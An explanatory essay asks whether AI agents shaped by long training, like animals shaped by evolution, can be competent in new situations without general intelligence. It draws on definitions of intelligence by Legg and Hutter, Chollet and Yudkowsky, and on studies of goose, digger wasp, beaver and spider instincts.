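# Can agents trained by long evolutionary-style experience act competently without general intelligence?

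## The question and the argument in outline

Some animals and computer programs do difficult things they never had to work out, because evolution or training gave them the skill. How competent could an artificial intelligence (AI) agent become in this way, even in situations new to it, if it lacked general intelligence? Definitions of general intelligence vary, but it is roughly the ability to master many kinds of task, including kinds that neither evolution nor training prepared the agent for.

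The garden cross spider, *Araneus diadematus*, builds an orb web, a wheel of radial threads overlaid with a sticky spiral. In *Experience and the orb web*, Reed, Witt and colleagues (1970) confined cross spiders in tubes for between three weeks and 194 days, some from before the age at which they would have built their first web. After release, the spiders built webs. Their first webs were always smaller and contained less thread, so confinement had an effect, but the spiders did not need practice to build. *Spider webs inspiring soft robotics* describes a fixed general schema that leaves ample room for adaptation to the site, with the spider using its front legs to measure distances such as the spacing of the spiral. According to Inside Science's *Choreographed Web-Building Routines Showcase Spiders' Architect Tendencies* (2021), orb weavers start without the final plan in mind. This is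 an inference from how they behave, since a plan inside a spider can't be observed directly.

The program is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built in the late 2010s to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. It learned from an enormous number of simulated matches. During a match, it turned the current state of the game into the next action several times a second, with no separate step for laying out and comparing plans. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), listed Dota with Go and StarCraft among the challenges that AI had met with policies "nowhere near generalising to anything else". Go is a less clear example, because strong Go programs also search through possible continuations before they move.

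### Policies, rewards and two loops of learning

In machine learning, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule, fixed or learned, that turns its observations into actions. In a program like OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the policy does well.

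The two common ways of doing this are reinforcement learning and selection. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Selection works on whole policies: the designer tests a population of them, keeps the best, copies these with random changes and tests again. Selection needs only one total score per policy, but it ignores what the agent could have learned from feedback along the way. Both methods take a vast number of trials, so researchers run them in simulation, an artificial environment inside a computer where failure does no harm and thousands of copies can run at once. "Evolutionary-style training" here means either method at this scale.

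Training of this kind forms an outer loop around the life of the individual. The inner loop is within-lifetime learning, the changes in behaviour that an individual acquires from its own experience. In *Evo-RL*, Hallawa, Born and colleagues (2020) built a small system with both loops. In the outer loop, 30 agents at a time went through 200 generations of selection, and the children inherited a tree of fixed reactions. In the inner loop, each agent had 10 practice episodes of reinforcement learning (60,000 across all agents and generations) and could learn what to do only in states that the inherited tree did not cover. The tasks were textbook exercises such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and the researchers switched off the reward in up to half of the possible states. On the pole-balancing task, agents relied more on inherited reactions as the share of states without reward grew. This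 is to be expected, since an individual learns nothing from a state that gives no feedback, whereas selection can still favour lineages that happen to handle that state well.

Hallawa and colleagues defined instinctive behaviour as behaviour that learning cannot alter. Animals, however, inherit the basic organisation of an instinctive behaviour, and experience may adjust it.

Reinforcement learning can happen in either loop, which causes confusion. A rat learns to press a lever for food within its lifetime. A game-playing program usually does its reinforcement learning before anyone uses it, and its weights then stay fixed. From the user's perspective, the program's millions of practice games are more like the spider's evolution than the rat's learning.

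### Dennett's four kinds of creature

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted minds by how they generate and test possible actions, and he pictured the kinds as the four floors of a tower.

Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Mutation and recombination produce candidate organisms blindly, and the designs of those that survive in their environment persist. Each creature's behaviour is fixed from birth. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can also change their behaviour during life. They try different actions, and built-in reinforcers make the successful ones more likely to recur. Natural selection produces these reinforcers, because a creature born with reward and punishment reversed would not survive long.

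In trial and error, an early error may be fatal. Popperian creatures avoid some of the danger by testing actions internally first, so that "our hypotheses die in our stead", a phrase Dennett takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. To do this, they need information about how the world responds to their actions. Machine-learning researchers call this information a world model if an agent can use it to predict the effects of its actions. Comparing actions by their predicted results before acting is called decision-time planning. Dennett warned against imagining this information as a replica of the world in the head. Even a trainee pilot who had only read a book about what can go wrong in the air would be far better off than one who found out by flying.

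Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, acquire tools for thinking from their culture, most importantly words. They use what others have discovered to come up with better options and to test those options better.

*Comment to Clatterbuck* (Dennett, 2018) describes the four kinds as deliberately oversimplified "cartoons or caricatures", and the floors do overlap. A rat that falls ill just once after eating a new food will avoid that food from then on. Dennett called this a simple substitute for a more comprehending model, since the rat gets some of the benefit of foresight from one crude association and is easy to trick for the same reason. He also placed very few animals on the lower floors alone. In *Kinds of Minds* he credited mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates with some ability to sort their options before acting, and thought that any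 purely Skinnerian creatures would be found among the simple invertebrates.

A program whose weights are fixed after training is Skinnerian while it trains and Darwinian once it is in use. This distinction makes at least one difference to competence in new situations, because an agent that has stopped learning cannot correct a response that becomes wrong when the world changes. Dennett, however, thought it made little difference where one draws the line between shaping by natural selection and shaping by experience.

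In these terms, the question is how much an agent can do from the two lower floors. Reaching the Popperian floor, where an agent sorts its options before acting, does not by itself amount to general intelligence. A fish could do this without being generally intelligent, and a Go program that searches thousands of continuations can only play Go.

### The premises

The case for competence without general intelligence has no single author. It is an assembly of points from several writers, some of whom would reject the conclusion:

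1. Enough varied experience yields policies that work across the range of that experience.
2. Such policies can consist of stored responses, that is, answers which training has already put into the policy, so that little remains to work out when the agent acts.
3. Many new situations are close enough to that range for the same policies to work.

Therefore an agent can be competent in new situations without general intelligence. Competence here means reliably reaching a goal across a stated range of situations, however the agent does it.

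Dennett supplies much of the support for premise 1. He pointed to the "surprising virtuosity" of simple networks that start wired more or less at random and adjust to the reinforcement they receive. They recognise patterns, control movement and generalise to new cases. But he added that some feats, such as learning from a single exposure, are plainly not the result of training.

He later claimed that nature is full of "competence without comprehension" and that comprehension is almost always optional, which supports premise 2. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects powerful AI to generalise widely, gives more reluctant support. In a written debate with Ngo in September 2021, he allowed that a "shallow mind" might prove the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by memorising a huge stock of patterns from practice against itself, without ever abstracting mathematics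 as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his model of intelligence. His imagined prover also searches deeply through possible proofs, so it does more than recall answers. The argument's conclusion can still hold, because an agent that plans within a single domain still lacks general intelligence. Premise 2 therefore claims more than the argument strictly requires.

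The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which can easily become circular. If "close enough" only means that the trained policy succeeds, the premise assumes what it should help to prove. To avoid this, one has to specify how a situation differs from training before seeing how the agent copes. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025) offers one way to do this. The experimenter lists the elements of an environment, lets the agent meet each of them and many partial combinations in training, and withholds one full combination for the test.

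### Two ways to resist the conclusion

One reply is that some important situations are not close enough to what the agent trained on. The Obelisk Team opened with a version of this reply, asserting that simpler organisms can handle problems like those they trained on but do badly with anything else. In their grid-world experiment, zombies cost the agent reward, "angels" killed zombies on contact, and certain blocks could be used once, either to kill something or to dig through a door. In the combination withheld from training, the zombies roamed free, the angels sat behind a door, and the agent had a single block. Using it to kill one zombie left the agent defenceless against the others, so the right move was to let the angels out.

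Before acting, the agent ran three simulated trials, which took place in its world model at test time. During training, its score after these trials rose while its score on the first trial fell. Planning therefore helped with a situation that was new in a precise sense, although the final score stayed well below the best possible. This evidence against stored responses is weakened by the training set-up. The team had selected training tasks for this gap between the first and last attempts, and the agent's score counted only the last, so little favoured a good first attempt. A fairer test of stored responses would use an agent trained to succeed on its first attempt.

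The other reply accepts that such agents could be competent but denies that they would lack general intelligence. On this view, broad enough training produces general reasoning anyway. Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that drives red cars. He argued that it could not become very good at that and remain unable to drive blue ones, because the patterns that training finds for red cars are so similar to those needed for blue. He suspected that far more distant skills also share a common core, so that what people use to reason about stone tools and about each other also helps them prove theorems.

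Ngo held a similar but more gradual view. He saw a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, because a system that stores more and more patterns has to start inferring parts of them from other parts, and if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually forms a world model. If he is right, there may be no definite point at which "without general intelligence" stops being true, which is a problem for both sides of the argument.

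The two also differed over how far a skill extends beyond its training. Ngo imagined an agent trained on scientific experiments lasting hours or days, which lost track of what it was doing when it ran for a week or a month because training had never rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, had trained on sequences of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, but Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised even by a hundredfold one.

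That was in 2021, when Yudkowsky could describe GPT-3, a language model released the year before, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. By 2025 the Obelisk Team credited large language models with immediate responses, learning from examples, following instructions and even spontaneous reasoning, though mostly within language. This supports the view that broad training also produces reasoning. But these models learn from human writing, so they start with many of the mind tools that Dennett's Gregorian creatures inherit from their culture. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of what an agent would gain from a long history of acting and being rewarded.

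The replies are in tension, because narrow training leaves out important situations, while training broad enough to include them may produce an agent that has general intelligence. The argument therefore works only if some intermediate range of training can cover those situations without producing general intelligence.

### How much is being claimed

What the argument must show depends on how strong a claim is made about competence without general intelligence. The weak version concerns competence in one niche. A cross spider, for example, is competent in a new situation when it fits a web to an arrangement of twigs that no spider has met before. Few people would call this general intelligence, and few dispute the weak version.

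A middle version of the claim covers many related environments, where layouts, opponents or physical details change while the elements stay familiar. The withheld combination in the grid world is a hard case for this version because each part was familiar, but the right action depended on how the parts worked together.

The strong version covers any work that humans do. Ngo accepted part of it in 2021. He expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research while still being far less general than people had thought such work required. But in his debate with Yudkowsky, he distinguished mathematics, which he thought was much more a matter of pattern recognition, from running a company, which requires long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods. Yudkowsky thought the difficulty already arose in science.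 A scientist has to come up with hypotheses about the real world and then find an experiment whose outcome would distinguish between them, and he counted that search as planning.

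## What general intelligence means, and what it would add

Psychologists have never agreed on what intelligence is. In the 1980s, two researchers asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define it, and the answers all differed somewhat (Chollet, 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*). Writers on AI mostly define it by how widely an agent succeeds, how efficiently it acquires new skills, or whether it can learn things that instinct did not prepare it for. Whether an agent could do everything people do without general intelligence depends on which definition one chooses.

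### Breadth of success

The AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on dozens of earlier definitions and arrived at this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent. Legg and Hutter treat it as a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and received so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. In other words, π is a policy.
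- μ is an environment, which takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
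- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of description halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one a weight of about a millionth.
- Υ, the weighted sum, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so they have to be weighted. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

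The choice of weights affects which agents rank highest. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did superbly in one fairly complex environment but could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter therefore ranked it below a very simple learning program that records the rewards following each action and usually repeats the action that has worked best. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

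The formula depends only on results. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward now, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, while one that considers the next two will climb. Planning can therefore raise the score, but a policy trained to climb every time would collect just as much without looking ahead.

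### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block challenged the view that inner workings don't matter to intelligence. He described an imaginary machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person. The machine seems to converse intelligently, but it only looks up each reply in a gigantic table that its makers filled in beforehand.

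Nobody could build the table, because it would need too many entries. Suppose the judge types 200 words, or about 1,000 characters, over a short conversation. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the judge could plausibly type about 2^1000, or 10^301, different things, and the table needs replies for all of them. After only about 50 words, the number of entries would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

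Legg and Hutter called such a table "unfeasibly gigantic" but accepted that, by their definition, it would be intelligent if it worked across a wide enough range of environments. They cared about what a machine can do, not how efficiently it does it. This is a little awkward, since in the same paper they say that handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and they tie intelligence to learning quickly.

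However, a table with a high score would look very much like a learner, because no agent in the framework starts out knowing which environment it is in. In a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads, "one" is the best guess if the coins are fair. But the table would also need entries that switch to another guess after a run of tosses suggesting a bias, and an outside observer could not distinguish that switch from learning.

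A brain or a neural network has far fewer than 10^301 parts, too few to store a separate answer for every situation. If it converses well, it must be producing many of its answers from shared parts. It could still be using a fixed policy that stores general patterns and combines them.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet, who created a well-known set of abstract puzzles for testing AI, argues that measuring success alone is a mistake because developers can produce as much of it as they like by giving a system enough priors or training data. Priors are knowledge the system has before it starts to learn. A spider's web-building comes mostly from priors, and the skill of OpenAI Five, the Dota program, came mostly from data.

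Chollet thought that people overlook this because they are used to judging other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program may have got its skill another way, in which case its play is evidence of its programmers' intelligence. He concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

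Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes this as the ratio of the speed of acquiring new skills to the experience, knowledge and built-in structure used to acquire them. Chollet's formal version also accounts for the range of tasks and how far each lies from what the system already knows. If one agent masters a new game in ten rounds and another needs ten million, they may score the same on a test of final skill, but their ratios will differ. Long evolutionary-style training increases the denominator, whether one counts it as experience or as priors.

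Chollet also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those also new to its developer, a distinction that matters for evolved and trained agents. A young spider has never seen a place to build a web, but its ancestors saw many, and natural selection shaped its behaviour to suit such places. Chollet credited humans with generalising to the second kind of situation too, because people now deal with situations that no human met during the species' evolution.

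He sorted generalisation into degrees. A system with local generalisation handles new examples of a familiar task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators could not foresee. His example was a robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation, which is what he meant by general intelligence, extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. By his standard, the middle version of the claim about trained agents is often modest. He counted success on unseen levels of a familiar video game as local generalisation, because the new levels came from the same source as the old ones.

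Not everyone accepts that intelligence is only efficiency at learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, approves of this definition but doubts that it covers everything so broad a concept includes. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) argues that a system that has stopped learning, and so has no such efficiency, may still be intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, and that tests of skill acquisition may measure only an aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

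### Learning what instinct did not prepare

Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" for whatever lets humans learn a wide variety of domains without needing a built-in instinct for each one. In his example, bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside. This definition leaves open how the ability works. It also doesn't require human-level ability, since a mind could in principle be weaker than a human's overall and still be able to learn almost anything.

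Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the idea in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales, though nothing in their ancestors' lives selected for either. They advise judging how general a mind is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. They admit they have no formal theory of generality and no way to quantify the range of environments and challenges.

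They illustrate the difference with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but she will struggle to get somewhere new without directions. Beth spends longer planning, but she can drive anywhere in town and use the map to avoid rush-hour traffic.

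Alice would do better with enough training. A town with 1,000 addresses has 999,000 routes from one address to another, and an agent trained long enough in simulation could learn them all. It would then be as competent as Beth until a street closed and every route along it failed. Beth's map covers only one town, but she is a good example of general intelligence because she could also learn the map of the next town, or something unrelated to maps.

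Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, similarly distinguishes two ways of building AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task, as OpenAI did for Dota. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from some tasks and then does well at new ones with little or no specific training. His example was GPT-2, an early language model that learned only to predict the next word and then set records on several other language tasks. He expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful, but not in jobs like a chief executive's.

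Ngo called the distinction a spectrum, partly because there is no single correct way to divide activity into tasks. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, then faced opponents with different styles. One can describe this as a single task, or as two tasks with generalisation from one to the other. Any claim that an agent was or wasn't prepared for a task also depends on how activity is divided into tasks.

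### Five cases compared

The table applies each definition to Block's machine, two game programs, an insect and a person. AlphaZero's learning algorithm needs to be distinguished from the players it trained, because the algorithm learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each player could play only one of them.

| | Breadth of success | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Learning beyond instinct or training |
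|---|---|---|---|
| Block's lookup table | High, if the table covers enough environments | Almost none, since its makers supplied every answer | None |
| Deep Blue | Very low: chess only | None: programmers supplied the skill | None |
| AlphaZero | Low for each player, higher for the algorithm | Low: few priors, but millions of practice games | None for each player, some for the algorithm |
| Honeybee | Low outside its natural surroundings | Some: it learns flowers quickly, with inherited help | Little |
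| Human | Uncertain on the formula, high for human tasks | High for human tasks | High |

The definitions differ most on whether the lookup table counts as generally intelligent. This affects the strong version of the claim, that a trained agent could do any work humans do without general intelligence. If general intelligence just means success across a range that wide, the claim contradicts itself, because any fixed policy that did all human work would be generally intelligent, even if every answer came straight from training.

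Under this formula, an agent could do all human work and still score low, because that work makes up only a tiny part of E. But people might score low too. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would do much better than some learning algorithms, given how specialised the brain is for information from human senses.

Under the other two definitions, the strong claim may be false, but it is consistent. An agent could finish training able to do every existing job, yet need another long round of training for a job invented a year later. General intelligence would remove the need for that extra round. Legg and Hutter similarly argued that if the rules of chess changed, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

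An agent with fixed weights may still have this ability, because its policy can take its whole history as input and so may pick up a new task from what it has just observed. If it does so efficiently and for enough kinds of task, it is generally intelligent under all three definitions. The strong claim therefore needs an agent whose training prepared it directly for the work rather than simply teaching it to learn.

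The definitions may also be harder to separate in practice than in theory. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, recorded when Ngo worked at OpenAI, Ngo described generality as coping with many environments, learning from few examples and acting coherently over long periods. He thought these were connected because an agent can memorise rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but has to learn more from less experience when it faces many environments, long tasks or little data. If so, whatever makes an agent broad enough for all human work will also make it an efficient learner, and the strong claim will fail for practical reasons. This is a conjecture, and Ngo said that nobody yet understood in detail how general intelligence works.

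### Is generality one thing, and does it come in degrees?

All three definitions assume that generality is useful to measure. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, questioned this in a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He pointed out that humans are far from fully general and would be hopeless at predicting the behavior of a randomly chosen complicated computer program. He also noted that AI had made great progress in narrow areas but very little in general intelligence, which he took as some evidence that generality is hard to achieve. That argument is weaker now that language models handle a wide variety of tasks.

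Armstrong's other argument rests on a hypothetical example rather than the record. Suppose a mind has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. Suppose also that minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their power is then 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is the best one to build, even though multiplying the scores penalises a weakness in any area. He invented the numbers to show that this could happen, so they aren't evidence that it does.

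Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, asked why evolution had not already produced species specialised in chemical engineering or programming, if specialists are so much better. Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good guide and noted that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised. He still believed that general intelligence was possible, and suspected that the most effective AI might combine a bare minimum of it with one overwhelming narrow strength.

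The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to putting minds on a single scale. They accept that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and that it is more general when it covers more goals and environments. But there are a great many goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so for any formula that scores a system, an equally plausible one will give it a very different score. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Neither one such mistake nor a high score on an IQ test is enough to tell whether a system has general intelligence.

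This is an objection to any single figure for generality, including Υ, but a weaker objection to rough comparisons. Ngo compared intelligence to size, which also has several dimensions, such as height and weight. Even if no formula for overall size is uniquely correct, some machines are plainly bigger than people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no sharp break between narrow and general minds. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play only chess. The algorithm behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was more general, because variants of it also mastered chess and Atari video games, but it still couldn't fetch milk from a shop.

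Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that a system either has general intelligence or does not. He compared this to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of Turing completeness is fundamentally more limited than one that has it. In his view, a mind becomes general when it can form any new abstraction it needs and use it to plan.

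Systems short of this threshold can still be impressive. Ruthenis imagined a language model as a huge collection of problem-solving modules with blanks to fill in. Given an equation with a nonsense word as the variable, the model puts the word into the right blank and solves the equation. It has adapted to something new, but only in a way that training had already prepared. He thought a large enough collection might eventually amount to full general intelligence, though this could be ruinously inefficient. He also accepted that a newly general system might be weak at first and hard to distinguish from one just short of the threshold.

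Critics replied that computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and that adding planning algorithms to them produced no sudden leap. One critic suggested that a smooth change could still have abrupt effects. For example, in the sum 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the total from 2 to 10, and once r reaches 1, the total grows without limit.

If Ruthenis is right, an agent just below the threshold could have a vast range of skills and still definitely lack general intelligence. But if generality comes in degrees, "without general intelligence" is incomplete unless we specify which kinds of task the agent cannot learn and how much experience it would need to learn the rest.

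## What instinct lets animals do

Writers on AI use animals as examples of competence without general intelligence. This comparison depends on instincts being flexible, and most are more flexible than a fixed series of movements. If they were fixed, they would fail as soon as the surroundings changed, and animals would give little support to the idea that stored responses can cope with new situations.

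An instinctive behaviour usually has a cue that starts it, sensory feedback that steers it and a condition that ends it. Many also rely on information that the animal learns from experience, such as the location of its nest. How well an animal copes with a change depends largely on which of these parts the change affects.

### The goose and its egg

The greylag goose nests on the ground, where eggs can easily roll away. When one does, the goose fixes its eyes on the egg, stretches its neck over it and rolls it back with the underside of its beak. *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (Lorenz and Tinbergen, 1938) made this a standard example in ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. If someone removes the egg after the goose starts pulling, the goose still draws its head all the way back.

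The "taxis" of the title is the part of the behaviour that the senses steer. An egg wobbles as it rolls, and the goose makes small sideways movements to keep it under the beak. Without an egg, these corrections stop, but the pull towards the nest still runs to its end. Because the corrections respond to feedback throughout, the goose can bring an egg home along a path no goose has taken before.

The cue is also imprecise. Müller points out in *The Foundations of Cognition*, a University of Basel course text, that geese treat a surprising variety of objects as eggs. This probably does a wild goose little harm, because most smooth, rounded objects beside its nest are eggs.

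Early ethologists emphasised the rigid part of instinct. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1958) explained that Lorenz called instinctive movements "fixed patterns" because all members of a species perform them in the same way, which suggested that animals inherit the timing of each muscle action. But Eibl-Eibesfeldt also described animals adding learned behaviour to an inherited pattern, for example when squirrels open nuts. Tinbergen at first pictured instinct as a built-in drive that worked rather like a hydraulic system. Critics objected that he took innateness for granted and that the model was physiologically implausible. He largely conceded, according to Beer (2020) in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*.

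### The digger wasp's endless loop

The best-known example of a rigid instinct is a story about *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp. The female paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. In the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance but goes inside alone again, and she does this every time the experimenter moves it, up to forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindlessness, and Dennett used the story repeatedly over 30 years.

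Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions by one wasp and the same persistence in every other wasp he tried in that colony. But in a second colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. At a third site, they went down alone every time. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tried the experiment on another species, and their wasp stopped going down alone after a few rounds. A popular biology book of 1931 reported both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result. The engineer Dean Wooldridge apparently took the story from that book but left out the Peckhams' result when he retold it in 1963, and cognitive scientists took their version from him.

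The largest test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She tried the trick on 31 wasps, moving the prey to up to 15 different spots within 8 centimetres of the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times. Ten broke out of the loop and took the prey in from where she had put it, five gave up searching, and four did not finish for other reasons. The loop is therefore fairly common but far from universal. The test ended after 15 moves, so it can't show how long the twelve persistent wasps would have continued.

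When Brockmann finally put the prey back exactly where the wasp had left it, the wasp always pulled it in. This suggests that the wasp follows a simple rule. If the prey is in its place when the wasp comes out, the wasp drags it inside. Otherwise, the wasp fetches the prey and starts this part of the routine again. Starting again makes sense because prey can easily get stuck in the nest if the wasp pulls it in badly. Brockmann found six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp reappeared, and she thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive.

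Walter Teschner, who studied a related genus in the 1950s, found another practical reason for the visit. Some of his wasps used it to turn round inside the burrow, so to skip it they had to learn to turn at the entrance, which took three or four rounds at most. He also watched a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar kept sliding away, a natural version of Fabre's trick. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned. It is unclear whether she worked out a solution or kept varying her grip until one worked.

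More impressively, females of one species in the same group of wasps look after several nests at once, each at a different stage. A female first inspects a nest without bringing food, then returns with caterpillars. Around 1940, the ethologist Gerard Baerends replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that he could change what was inside. He found that the wasp adjusted her deliveries to the size of the larva and the number of caterpillars left, and that a single inspection could influence her for the rest of that day and even the next. Yet when he moved the caterpillar while she was taking it in, she could repeat the same actions up to twenty times.

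The wasp appears to inherit the sequence of inspecting, supplying and closing a nest, but she has to find out how much food each nest needs. She can adjust the amount because her inherited routine includes a step for measuring what the nest needs. She is much less flexible about the last few centimetres of the delivery, where she rarely needs a different order of actions in nature.

### What starts a beaver building

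Beavers may not need to understand what a dam is for in order to build one. The Swedish ethologist Lars Wilsson tested how much of the skill is inborn by raising young beavers apart from their parents. When he released them into running water, they built nearly perfect dams at the first attempt, according to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*.

Wilsson then looked for the cue that triggers building. In still or silently moving water, the beavers burrowed into the mud and built nothing. When he played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, they piled material on the loudspeaker, even on a dry concrete floor. They did not plug a pipe that visibly but silently let water out through a dam, as Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver* also recounts.

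A simple rule could produce much of this behaviour: put material where the sound of running water is loudest, and stop when the sound stops. On a real dam, the noise guides the beaver to the leak, and silence usually means the leak is sealed. The beaver doesn't need to represent the pond or the water level, and the rule works for leaks of any shape. A loudspeaker misleads the beaver because it plays the sound without the water.

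The psychologist Hartman reached a partly similar result with one young beaver. *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow* (1975) reports that the beaver did not respond systematically to changes in water level but went to great lengths to avoid flowing water. When Hartman separated the flow from its sound, the beaver avoided the sound. However, the Polish zoologist Wirgiliusz Żurowski reported that the beaver fled to a safer den when it heard the recordings and never built in response.

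Żurowski doubted that sound explains dam-building in the wild. For *Building activity of beavers* (1992), he followed beavers reintroduced to two Polish lake districts. They built 27 dams at 17 sites, and he could hear flowing water at only one of these sites before there was a dam. He never found beavers building dams along the lower Krutynia, a river with many noisy spots and plenty of winter food on its banks. But that river was already more than a metre deep, and beavers depend on water for safety. Elsewhere, they seemed to build when the water was too shallow, or when they needed safe access to fresh food. On one forest brook, two groups used up the food around their ponds, and each then built another dam a few dozen metres downstream.

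This is evidence against a single acoustic trigger for dam-building, though Żurowski could judge only what was audible to a human and could not test what set off each dam. He suggested that sound mainly tells beavers about damage to an existing dam, and that safety is the main reason they build. Wilsson also thought building depended on more than the sounds used in the loudspeaker experiments. He thought that season, pregnancy and the presence of young all affected it, and that water rising into the nest could set off lodge-building, which in turn encouraged dam-building. Each of these cues could be simple, yet together they would let beavers build in roughly the right places and at the right times without working out the whole plan.

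### An orb web without gravity

Spiders are a better test of how an instinct copes with novelty, because researchers have studied them in weightlessness, which their ancestors never experienced. *Spiders in space* (Zschokke, Countryman and Cushing, 2020) reports on two young golden silk orb weavers that lived on the International Space Station in 2011, while two others lived in identical boxes on Earth. Cameras photographed them about every five minutes for roughly two months. In Chollet's terms, the situation was new to the "developer" (evolution) as well as to the system (the spider).

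On Earth, this species places the hub of its web, where the spider waits, near the top edge. It waits facing downwards and has most of the web below it, probably because spiders run down faster than they run up. The researchers measured the imbalance as

$$\text{asymmetry} = \frac{u - l}{u + l}$$

where *u* is the distance from the hub to the highest part of the sticky spiral and *l* is the distance to the lowest part. A web with its hub in the middle scores 0. One web from Earth scored −0.83, which means that the part below the hub was almost 11 times as long as the part above. A fairly symmetric web from orbit scored −0.23, a ratio of only 1.6.

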